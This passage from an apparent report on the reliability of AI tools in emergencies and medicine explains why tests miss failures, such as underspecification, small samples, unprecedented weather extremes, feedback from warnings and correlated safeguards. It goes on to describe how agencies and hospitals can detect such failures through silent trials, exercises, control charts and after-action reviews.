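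When the department's staff tried a prototype, it became clear that the variety of callers mattered more than the variety of incidents, which the researchers had assumed was the trainees' main need. A heart attack reported by a calm English speaker requires different skills from one reported by someone who is panicking and speaks little English. The staff had asked for "more realistic" scenarios, but could not explain what was missing until they had a working system to criticise. They then brought in recordings of real calls to show the researchers what they meant.

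The language models also had trouble grading the calls. In early experiments, the success rate of one model, Llama 3.2, fell from 78% to 42% when the transcript and rules grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (word fragments). The team therefore turned 1,651 protocol requirements into formal rules and used the models only to answer narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker had asked for the address. On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts about 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the best method that used only a language model.

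Users' complaints did not reliably identify software faults. In 28% of the error reports, recordings and logs showed that the trainee had made the mistake. One trainee had asked for an address but had not confirmed it, and thought the software had wrongly withheld credit. Chen and Ma attribute such reports to stress, though misunderstanding the rule would explain this example just as well. Changing the software in response to every report would have made the training less strict. The department's quality assurance staff now check each report against the recording first.

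Trainees also gave up less often after the software began mentioning what they had done well. In difficult scenarios, they completed 89% of sessions, up from 76%. There was no comparison group, so other changes to the system may have contributed.

Chen and Ma did not measure whether the trainees handled live calls better afterwards. The Oxford results are a reason to check, because the simulated patients there were more consistent and easier to help than real people. Nashville's simulated callers are designed to be more varied, but a trainee could still learn to handle simulated panic and be unprepared for a real caller who, for example, drops the phone.

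## Why tests miss these failures

Nashville's trainees can practise only with the kinds of callers that somebody built into the system, and every test in the six cases has a similar limit. Tests can also miss failures because a model passes a small test by luck, changes the events it predicts, or fails on the same day as the people who check it. Researchers have isolated some of these problems in controlled experiments, but the evidence for others is mainly arithmetic.

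### Many different models can earn the same score

Training selects a model with a small average error on recorded data, and usually many different models qualify. When these models score equally well on a test but behave differently outside it, the problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea in this form.

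Their simplest example is a textbook epidemic model with two unknown numbers: $\beta$, the rate at which infected people infect others, and $D$, the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate

$$r=\beta-\frac{1}{D}.$$

From early case counts, we can estimate the growth rate $r$, but not the transmission rate $\beta$ or the infectious period $D$ separately. If infections grow by about 10% a day, $r$ is about 0.1 per day. Each infected person infects $R=\beta D=1+rD$ people at the start, and the share of the population infected at the peak is $1-(1+\ln R)/R$.

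| | People infectious for 2 days | People infectious for 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate $r$ | 0.1 a day | 0.1 a day |
| $R$ | 1.2 | 3 |
| Infected at the peak, in a city of one million | about 15,000 | about 300,000 |

Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, so no test on those weeks can distinguish them. When D'Amour's team changed only the starting guess for $D$, the fitted epidemics varied widely, and their peaks could differ by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

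Large machine-learning models have the same problem, but with millions of unknown numbers instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the standard test were not reliably better on the distorted images, so choosing the top scorer would not have helped.

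The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The test with the new camera had only 287 images, but the smaller sample was not enough to explain the extra variation. This suggests that the new camera affected some copies more than others, rather than making all ten worse by a similar amount.

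Hospital records give a model even more ways to make correct predictions for poor reasons. D'Amour and colleagues report that good test scores did not determine how much a model for predicting kidney injury relied on the timing of blood tests rather than their results. Staff change their testing routines in a crisis, and such a change made the Toronto model described earlier perform much worse for some patients.

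A recent driving study shows that model rankings from one environment may not hold in another. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran driving models in six simulated combinations of town and weather. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of environments, at least two models swapped places. The models differed in design and score, so this shows unstable rankings rather than underspecification in the strict sense.

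The same team then tested models on a full-size car. One model finished all five trips along a 143-metre route. The researchers trained it further on 2,667 local samples, and its error on held-out recordings fell, but the retrained version drifted out of its lane on both of its trips. If the two versions were equally reliable, there would be about a 1 in 21 chance that both failures happened with the retrained one. That is reasonable evidence that the extra training did harm, but it comes from seven trips on one road.

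### A short clean record proves little

Tests of emergency systems often have to rely on samples this small. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ at each event, and one event doesn't affect the next. The chance of no failures in $n$ events is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

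The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Events without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A model that handles 20 emergencies perfectly could still fail in one out of seven. To show that it fails in fewer than 1%, it would have to handle about 300 emergencies without a failure, which would take 300 years in a county with one major evacuation a year. The Los Angeles alert software had been used in only one fire before January 2025, too few to rule out even a high failure rate.

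Even these bounds are too optimistic, because they assume independent trials. ChatGPT Health gave 128 correct responses about four dangerous illnesses. If those were independent trials, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.3%. But its errors in the main test were mostly about asthma, so its responses about any one illness may tend to be all right or all wrong. In that case, the 128 responses amount to only four trials, and the chatbot could still fail on half of all dangerous illnesses.

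Fires have the same structure. Forty alerts from one fire share the same wind, smoke and camera positions, so the fortieth success adds little to the first. A standard correction for $n$ results that come in groups of $m$ is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. Three hundred clean alerts from ten fires, with 30 alerts each and a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 19 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 14%. A tester who has seen no failures can't even estimate $\rho$ from the results, because every result is the same.

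Epidemic waves are even harder to use as test cases. Each wave leaves behind immunity and changed habits, so the next one depends on the last but doesn't repeat it. Combining records of fires or outbreaks from many places adds real trials, but records from Canadian forests may not apply to a Californian suburb.

### When the emergency is stronger than anything in the data

The worst emergencies may have no precedent in the records. The best evidence on how AI models handle such events comes from weather forecasting, because researchers have decades of global data and can compare AI forecasts with those from models that solve the equations of physics.

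In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created such an emergency artificially. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They removed every sample from the 1979 to 2015 training data in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained control versions on data that was missing a random quarter but included all the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

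| Removed from training | Ordinary global weather | Strength of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | accurate | fairly accurate, slightly too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | equally accurate | about the same |
| Strong storms in one ocean | equally accurate | partly captured in that ocean |
| Strong storms everywhere | equally accurate | far too weak |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows what the bottom row would mean for a forecaster. Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5 strength, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and never exceeding a moderate Category 3 over five days. Neither the output, the usual global scores, nor the results for weaker cyclones indicated a problem.

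The training data contained pressures this low, but only in storms outside the tropics, which draw their energy from a different process. Hurricane Lee would therefore have passed a simple check that each input lies within its range in that data.

The version trained without strong storms still predicted the paths of Category 5 cyclones about as well as the full version, because large-scale winds steer a storm, and those winds are not rare. Versions trained on strong storms from only one of the two main oceans could partly predict them in the other. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the full one. Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model because training 25 copies was already expensive. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but did not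 test any.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested other AI models on weather that actually broke records. It defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. It compared the AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

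Across all weather in 2020, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi beat the physics-based model HRES at predicting temperature for most forecast lengths, and all three main AI models beat it on wind. But HRES beat all three on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts could not go far beyond it. HRES's errors depended much less on that margin, probably because its equations don't depend on whether a temperature has occurred before.

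Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell could favour a model that predicts too many records. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast itself had exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better. The 2020 data contain 162,751 heat records, but one heatwave can set a record in many neighbouring grid cells, so the number of separate events is far smaller. The same pattern appeared in 2018, which somewhat strengthens the result.

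Zhang's team studied only deterministic models, which give a single forecast. Physics World reports that the team is now testing probabilistic models, which produce many possible forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from the insurer AXA, already tests such models on tropical cyclones. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN model gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI models are good only at ordinary weather.

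FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds for much of the forecast period, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The training data may be part of the cause, because ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds. FGN was trained further on ECMWF's operational data, but its winds stayed close to ERA5's. The study also included every storm of at least hurricane strength that met its tracking rules, and most of these were presumably no stronger than storms in the training data. The study therefore doesn't contradict the experiment in which FourCastNet was trained without strong storms.

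Other results are mixed. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare paths with a sudden turn. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) describes a cyclone model trained only on data from the western North Pacific and reports that it also works in five other ocean regions.

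Judging by the successes, a model can often handle an event that is new to one place if a physically similar event, about as strong, has happened somewhere else. A fire agency checking whether tomorrow's wind is outside the range of the model's training data therefore needs records from beyond its own county.

### When people follow the warning

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it was supposed to predict. This is the feedback effect mentioned earlier. The result that matters is then an average over $Q_f$, the cases that the model itself helps to shape:

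$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}_{Q_f}[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

An ordinary test scores every model on the same cases. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, because the forecast doesn't change the hurricane, but not for a warning, because people act on it and can change what happens.

Suppose a model warns staff which patients will need intensive care within a day. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would need it without early treatment, and the model flags 80 of those 100 and 80 of the other 900. Early treatment then keeps 60 of the 80 correctly flagged patients out of intensive care.

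| | Staff can't see the alerts | Staff act on every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged patients who need intensive care | 80 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who need intensive care | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 50% | 13% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model made the same predictions in both columns, and in the right-hand one it helped 60 people avoid intensive care. Yet in the hospital's records, the model would appear to have become much worse. If engineers retrained it on those records, it would learn that patients with these signs rarely need intensive care. It might then stop flagging them, and 60 such patients would again need intensive care.

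Feedback can also make a model look better than it is, as may have happened in the 2026 study of Epic's newer sepsis model. The steady sepsis rates in that study don't rule this out, because prevented cases and extra diagnoses could have offset each other. None of the studies in the six cases measured how much successful warnings lowered a model's apparent accuracy, so the size of that effect in practice is unknown.

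A silent trial measures predictions well because it avoids feedback, but it can't show what happens when people act on those predictions. More records from live use don't solve the problem either, because when a flagged patient stays well, the alert may have been false or may have prevented harm. Hiding alerts at random could separate these cases in Copenhagen, but no agency could reasonably hide evacuation warnings from randomly chosen streets.

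### Several safeguards can fail on the same day

Agencies rarely rely on a model alone. If a camera system misses a fire, someone may report it by phone, or staff may notice it on another screen. Multiplying the failure rates of these three safeguards correctly estimates the chance that all of them miss the fire only if they fail independently.

Suppose each safeguard fails on 1% of ordinary days and on 50% of disaster days, and one day in 100 is a disaster. Each safeguard then fails on 1.49% of all days.

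| | Chance that all three fail on a given day | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the average rates | $0.0149^3\approx0.0000033$ | once in about 830 years |
| Allowing for disaster days | $0.99\times0.01^3+0.01\times0.5^3\approx0.00125$ | once in about 2.2 years |

Multiplying the average rates gives a figure that is too low by a factor of almost 380, even though each average is correct. Nearly all the joint failures happen on disaster days. A year of ordinary testing could measure each rate accurately and still lead to this underestimate.

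The result is different for a chain in which every step has to work, such as a camera, a network and a dispatcher. Multiplying the average success rates gives a 4.4% chance that something breaks, slightly above the true figure of 3.8%. But this estimate doesn't show that the chance rises to 88% on a disaster day.

The numbers are invented, but the January 2025 fires had this pattern. The wind that spread the fires also grounded aircraft, and the traffic jam that held up residents cut off the speed data a route planner would need. Most products in RAND's survey need a continuous connection, so one network failure could stop several at once. A surge can also overwhelm the staff who are supposed to catch the software's errors.

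Adding more AI models may give less protection than expected, because the models can make the same errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the weather models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. If three such models agree, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that predict the consequences of actions, describes a similar risk when one model both predicts the future and scores possible actions, since the same error can affect both the choice of action and the check on it.

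Damaged input data may also be hard to spot from the forecast. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) reports that a later version of FourCastNet kept the structure of its forecast even when the researchers considerably disturbed its starting data. This is useful if a few sensors are noisy, but the model also turned random starting data into coherent weather. A forecaster who received such a forecast during a data failure would have no obvious reason to distrust it.

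### Are these just ordinary engineering faults?

Many of these faults are not special to AI, and better testing would have revealed them. A load test would have shown that Copenhagen's servers were too small, and a test with a missing outline would have exposed the flaw in the Los Angeles alert software. In the driving study, the highest-scoring model finished none of its five trips. Huang and colleagues had already excluded it because it missed the 1.2-second deadline with every plan when timed on the car itself.

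The objection is weaker for conditions nobody has thought to test. Bridge builders can calculate the effect of a load they have never applied because they know the laws that govern steel. Someone with only a learned model and its test scores has no comparable way to calculate how the model will behave outside its data. The results for record-breaking weather suggest that this difference matters in practice.

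Better tests and more varied data can reduce underspecification. Each new camera, hospital or type of fire rules out some of the models that had looked equally good. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. But their analysis of a simplified neural network indicates that the problem would remain. For any one trained network, they could find a small change in the inputs that tripled its error while hardly affecting other networks with the same test score. Testers would have to find the change that causes errors in the particular model they plan to use.

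Simulation can help most with extremes. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany (KIT, 2026), where Zhang works, lists possible remedies that include adding simulated extreme events to the training data and using models that combine learning and physics. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show one way to produce simulated extremes. They searched for small changes to the weather at the start of Hurricane Fiona in 2022 that would turn it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm followed a path similar to Sandy's, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower.

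An emergency planner could use a simulated storm like this today. Using it to train a forecasting model is riskier, because the model would also learn any mistakes in the simulation. Sun and colleagues warn that generative AI has not yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data, and they consider storms from physics-based models more promising. A common remedy is to give rare events more weight in training, but this can't help when the data contain none.

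Simulated events can only partly make up for a shortage of real ones. If 300 simulated fires all come from one simulator, they share its assumptions about wind and embers, so they are not 300 independent trials. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulated test's value depends on whether it covers the conditions of real use and is independent of the system being tested.

More data and better simulation help least with feedback. A simulator can include people who respond to warnings, but its builders have to guess how they will respond, and the Los Angeles fires showed how hard that is. People's responses can also change with experience. After two false alarms, residents may ignore a third warning that is correct.

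Data can help planners estimate how often safeguards fail together, though there are few disasters to learn from. How much the safeguards depend on each other is a result of design, and an agency can reduce that dependence by keeping a copy of the model that works offline, using a second forecast based on physics, and having alerts checked by staff who have no other duties during a surge.

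## How the failures are found

Agencies can look for these failures before a tool goes live, while staff are using it and after an emergency. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper about choosing heart drugs, sets out a sequence for developing and testing medical AI. Researchers develop a model on old records, test it on records from other places and later dates, run it without showing clinicians its output, study how clinicians use it, compare patients in a randomised trial and then keep monitoring the model.

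Few products go through all of these stages. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only about 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness.

### Testing on another site's records

External validation is relatively easy because the records already exist. A hospital can find out whether the model is less accurate on its own patients before installing anything. But old records can make information look available earlier than it was. For example, if a nurse takes blood at noon and the laboratory reports the result at 1:30 p.m., but the archive files it under noon, a test of the model's 12:15 p.m. prediction will include a result that would not yet have been available in live use.

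*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that some models depend on tests that doctors order only once they suspect an illness, so an early warning system may lack its main inputs when a warning would be most useful. The paper recommends checking that the inputs exist at the stage where staff would use the model. It also recommends reporting how often the model's signal came before clinicians recognised the problem, and by how long.

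### Silent trials

A silent trial can reveal these timing problems because the model has to work with whatever data have arrived. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software they used at three institutions to run such trials on AI that reads tissue slides. The software records whether the system found the eligible cases, whether each run succeeded and how long the result took. Some of these faults can show up on the first day, but measuring accuracy takes longer because it requires knowing the outcomes.

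A silent trial can miss a short emergency. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model that predicted, at admission, how long heart patients would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results for 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024, so one bad week would make up only about a quarter of a monthly figure. If no emergency happens during a trial, the trial can't measure how the model performs in one.

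The quality of silent trials also varies. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), researchers who led a review of silent trials say that some used measures with no clinical value and that no formal guidelines exist for running them.

Even a well-run silent trial can't show whether operators would ignore correct alerts, follow wrong ones or tire of them all, because operators never see the output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a trial in which radiologists could not see the AI's findings. The paper describes this as a safety benefit because it removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This protected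 patients, but it also prevented the trial from measuring automation bias.

One solution is to show the output to only some of the staff. The health care provider Penda Health did this with AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' decisions during patient visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that the software ran for everyone, but only one randomly assigned group of clinicians saw its alerts. The researchers could then compare what clinicians did with and without an alert in similar situations. Because each clinician stayed in one group, those without alerts had less chance to learn from them than Copenhagen's dispatchers, who handled calls with and without alerts.

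### Exercises with deliberate faults

An exercise can include failures that an ordinary test leaves out. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends testing medical AI before live use on deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal or anatomy absent from the training data. Emergency agencies could similarly run exercises with poor connections and too few staff.

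| Fault | What the exercise team does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Cuts the network for ten minutes, then for a day | Time until staff notice and switch to another method |
| Wrong input | Supplies wind readings that are three hours old | Whether the software or anyone on duty spots the error |
| Missing input | Sends an evacuation alert without its map outline | Whether the software blocks the message |
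| Absent staff | Removes the person who updates the data | How long the model runs on old data |

How quickly staff notice a failure matters especially, because a disconnected alert system can look the same as a quiet day. A visible sign that the model has processed new data in the last few minutes would help them tell the difference.

Exercises give results the same day, but they include only faults that somebody thought of. Staff also know that an exercise is coming and may be more alert than usual. A single failure is enough to show that something needs fixing, but the small-sample problems described earlier make one pass weak evidence that the system is reliable.

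### Testing people and AI together

Copenhagen's dispatchers sometimes failed to act on a correct alert. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and colleagues describe their 2025 experiment on the opposite problem, in which a person believes an AI that is wrong.

In one study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients with an emergency and low concern for the others. The study compared four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, a display of vital signs with AI notes highlighting relevant data, and the prediction and notes together.

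Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Notes without predictions had a similar but weaker effect.

A result can be more than 100% worse because the researchers measured changes as a percentage of the gap between participants' normal ratings of the two kinds of patient. Suppose people without AI rate emergency patients 7 on average and other patients 4. A 100% loss would mean rating emergency patients 4, the same as patients who are not in danger.

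An average could hide this harm. Suppose every correct prediction improves performance by 60% and every misleading one worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of their ranges. If 10% of predictions are misleading, performance improves by 43% on average. If a surge raises that share to 40%, performance worsens by 7%. The break-even point is about 36%. Less extreme predictions probably have smaller effects, but this rough calculation shows how a tool that helps on ordinary days could make people worse at their jobs in an emergency.

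Some of the algorithm's hardest cases were easy for participants working alone, but its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those cases too. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was right. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on human review to catch the model's errors.

Almost all the participants in the experiment were students, and a dozen licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects against being misled by the predictions. Participants judged past cases and could not examine the patients. The researchers are developing software for this kind of testing, so they have an interest in its adoption. Even so, the effect of misleading predictions is too large to dismiss, and it would be hard to find by testing the nurses and the algorithm separately.

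Morey and colleagues recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI output and reporting each result separately. They acknowledge that such tests are slower and more expensive than automated ones and need expert planning. They also warn against simply patching each error a test finds, because every test misses some. Few researchers seem to evaluate people and AI together in practice. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* covers 13 reports on AI systems that can carry out tasks for nurses, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together live.

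### What staff can monitor during use

Once a tool is live, its users can monitor four kinds of information, which arrive at different speeds.

| Information | Likely delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as missing or unusual readings | Minutes to hours | A familiar reading that now means something else |
| Number of alerts | Hours to a day | Whether the alerts are correct |
| Operators' responses | Hours to weeks | Whether the operator or the model was right |
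| Outcomes | Days to months | What would have happened without the alert |

*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends tracking how often nurses override the AI, along with near misses and signs of alert fatigue. It also recommends giving nurses a way to report suspected faults without fear of punishment. Override rates need careful interpretation because a high rate may mean that the model is wrong or that staff distrust it, while a very low rate may mean that it is accurate or, as the nurse experiment suggests, that people are accepting its mistakes.

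### How a control chart detects a change

A control chart separates a real change from day-to-day variation. One common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small increases that would not look unusual on any single day. Let $x_t$ be the number of alerts on day $t$, $\mu$ the normal daily average and $k$ an allowance for minor variation. The running total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k).$$

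Suppose a hospital normally has 40 alerts a day and sets the allowance at 3. Each day, it subtracts 43 from the number of alerts and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. It investigates when the total passes 32.

| Day | Alerts | Alerts minus 43 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 41 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 52 | +9 | 9 |
| 5 | 49 | +6 | 15 |
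| 6 | 56 | +13 | 28 |
| 7 | 53 | +10 | 38 |

The increase starts on day 4, and the chart detects it on day 7. If alerts occur independently, daily counts around an average of 40 have a standard deviation of about 6.3. A simpler rule that flags any day more than three standard deviations above average would need at least 59 alerts in a day, so it would not have flagged any day that week. Under the same assumption, the CUSUM chart would give a false alarm about once every year or two. Real alert counts vary more because they also depend on the weekday and season, so a hospital should set the limits from its own records.

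The chart detects a change in the number of alerts but doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. The last two columns below give two explanations for the 53 alerts on day 7.

| | Normal day | More patients are seriously ill | The model mistakes a new virus for sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 40 | 53 | 53 |
| Correct alerts | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 30% | 9% |

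Accuracy can also fall without affecting the chart. If the hospital still had 40 alerts but only two were correct, the running total would stay near zero.

How early a hospital notices a failure also depends on which measure it tracks. In the 24-hospital study of sepsis alerts, the share of patients with an alert rose before the total number of alerts did, so charting that share would probably have given an earlier warning.

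Deciding how to respond to a detected change is especially hard in a disaster. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report for the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that apparent drift may be the disaster the model is supposed to handle. A flood model, for example, should receive extreme rainfall readings during a flood. Shutting it down because the readings are unusual would remove it just when people need it, but the fact that the rain is real isn't enough reason to trust the model, which may never have learned from such a storm.

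### Why outcomes often come too late

A hospital can tell whether its alerts are still accurate only by checking them against patient outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in positive predictive value from 20% to 10%, it would need to check roughly 110 alerts. At 40 alerts a day, it would collect enough in three days, but staff would still have to wait for diagnoses and review the records. The whole process may be fast enough for an epidemic that lasts for months.

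It is far too slow for a fire, when people may have only an hour or two to leave. Each fire also gives an evacuation model just one main outcome.

The feedback effect described earlier can also hide what would have happened without an evacuation or treatment. Analysts can simulate a fire that nobody responds to, but the result depends on the simulator. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases, as suggested for the fire cameras, can reveal missed events but not what a correct alert prevented.

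### When to pause a tool

Because outcomes are known late, agencies need rules for acting on incomplete evidence. Barr and colleagues recommend an off switch for the whole system and for individual features, with a clear decision about who may use it. They also recommend that staff practise working without the AI, and that the software warn users when its data are too poor and show what is missing. The recommendations are sensible, but the report does not test how well they work in a disaster.

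*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends introducing language-model features to a limited group first, with stopping criteria set in advance. This makes the criteria harder to relax when results are poor. The Forecast Hub, by contrast, chose its rule for dropping forecasts after seeing the results.

Pausing a tool can also do harm. In the earlier example of a dusty day, most camera alerts were false, but the cameras still detected all ten fires. Switching them off because of the false alerts would have meant losing ten early warnings. A fair comparison is between the tool and the manual alternative on the same day, which may also be worse than usual because phone lines are busy and too few staff are available.

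The rule used earlier for evacuation decisions, $p>C/L$, can also show when alerts are worth checking. Let $p$ be the share of alerts that are correct, $C$ the value of the staff time needed to check one, and $L$ the value of the loss that a correct alert prevents. If a check takes ten minutes and a correct alert is worth two hours of staff time, checking is worthwhile when more than about 8% of alerts are correct. If a surge makes each minute of staff time twice as valuable but the benefit of a correct alert stays the same, the threshold rises to about 17%. Alerts that are correct 12% of the time would be worth checking on an ordinary day but not during the surge. By this reasoning, Michigan's pause could have been right even if the model was as accurate as before.

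Before hiding a model's alerts, agencies can often take smaller steps, such as silencing repeat alerts, raising the threshold or assigning one person to check them. If they do hide the alerts, they should keep the model running in the background where possible, so they can later use its predictions to assess what harm the pause did and whether it was justified.

### Trials after deployment

A randomised trial can show whether a tool improves outcomes. Monitoring cannot easily show this because other things change at the same time. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should judge medical AI by its effect on patients, as they would a treatment. It acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive and recommends making more use of existing data first. One method, off-policy evaluation, uses records of past decisions and outcomes to estimate how a different decision rule would have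 performed. This works only if staff sometimes made the alternative choice in similar cases. If officials always evacuated a town in strong wind, their records show little about what happens when people stay.

An agency that wants every site to get the tool eventually can introduce it in a random order. Suppose eight hospitals start using a tool, one each month. After four months, half have it. If flu then raises deaths by 20% everywhere, comparing deaths before and after the tool's introduction could make the tool look responsible for the increase. Comparing hospitals with and without the tool in the same month would avoid this mistake. But with only eight hospitals, one unusual outbreak could still distort the result, and once all eight have the tool, there is no group left for comparison.

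Both designs can take months or years, and a trial that ends before an emergency cannot measure how the tool performs in one.

### After-action reviews and incident reports

An after-action review can reconstruct a single failure in much more detail than a trial can. Barr and colleagues recommend keeping records of the model version, the data it used, its stated confidence and what users did in response. Without these records, reviewers may be unable to tell whether a bad decision came from the model, old data or a person who disagreed with a correct prediction.

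The first Los Angeles review lacked important text messages and did not cover the mistaken countywide alert, which shows why records and scope matter. Reviews also usually follow disasters that went badly. If a model makes the same mistake in a small fire and nobody gets hurt, there may be no review.

Incident databases collect reports from many places, so they can reveal that separate agencies have had the same fault. They are much less useful for estimating how often it happens. The number of reports is

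$$R=n\times p\times r,$$

where $n$ is how many times people used the tool, $p$ is the share of uses that failed and $r$ is the share of failures that somebody reported. A database usually contains only $R$.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Share reported | 30% | 5% |
| Reports | 30 | 5 |

Tool A has six times as many reports as tool B, but tool B fails 100 times as often. Reports can also increase simply because more people use a tool or because a news story prompts them to report problems.

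Staff may report only a very small share of failures. *Bending the patient safety curve*, an older paper about patient safety in general, states that voluntary reporting and manual reviews detect less than 10% of safety problems. Staff probably report even less during a disaster, when they have the least time. Some reports are also mistaken, as Nashville's call-taking trainers found.

### Requirements and actual monitoring

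Much of the advice on monitoring AI after deployment leaves out the details. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2024 review which found that 84% of frameworks for introducing health AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. The paper finds that practical standards remain incomplete on which measures to track, what result should lead to action, how often to review a model and who is responsible.

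There is even less evidence about actual practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds limited direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, change and retire their models, so it is hard to say what share of hospitals monitor their AI properly, or at all.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both call for human oversight, but Morey and colleagues object that neither examines how AI changes the overseer's judgement. Their nurse experiment supports this objection, since a hospital could have a nurse check every prediction and still get worse decisions.

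In December 2025, Barr and colleagues recommended that policymakers set minimum requirements for record-keeping, data quality and drift detection in US emergency management. In RAND's market survey, Jensen and colleagues found that vendors of fewer than 1% of products claimed to follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

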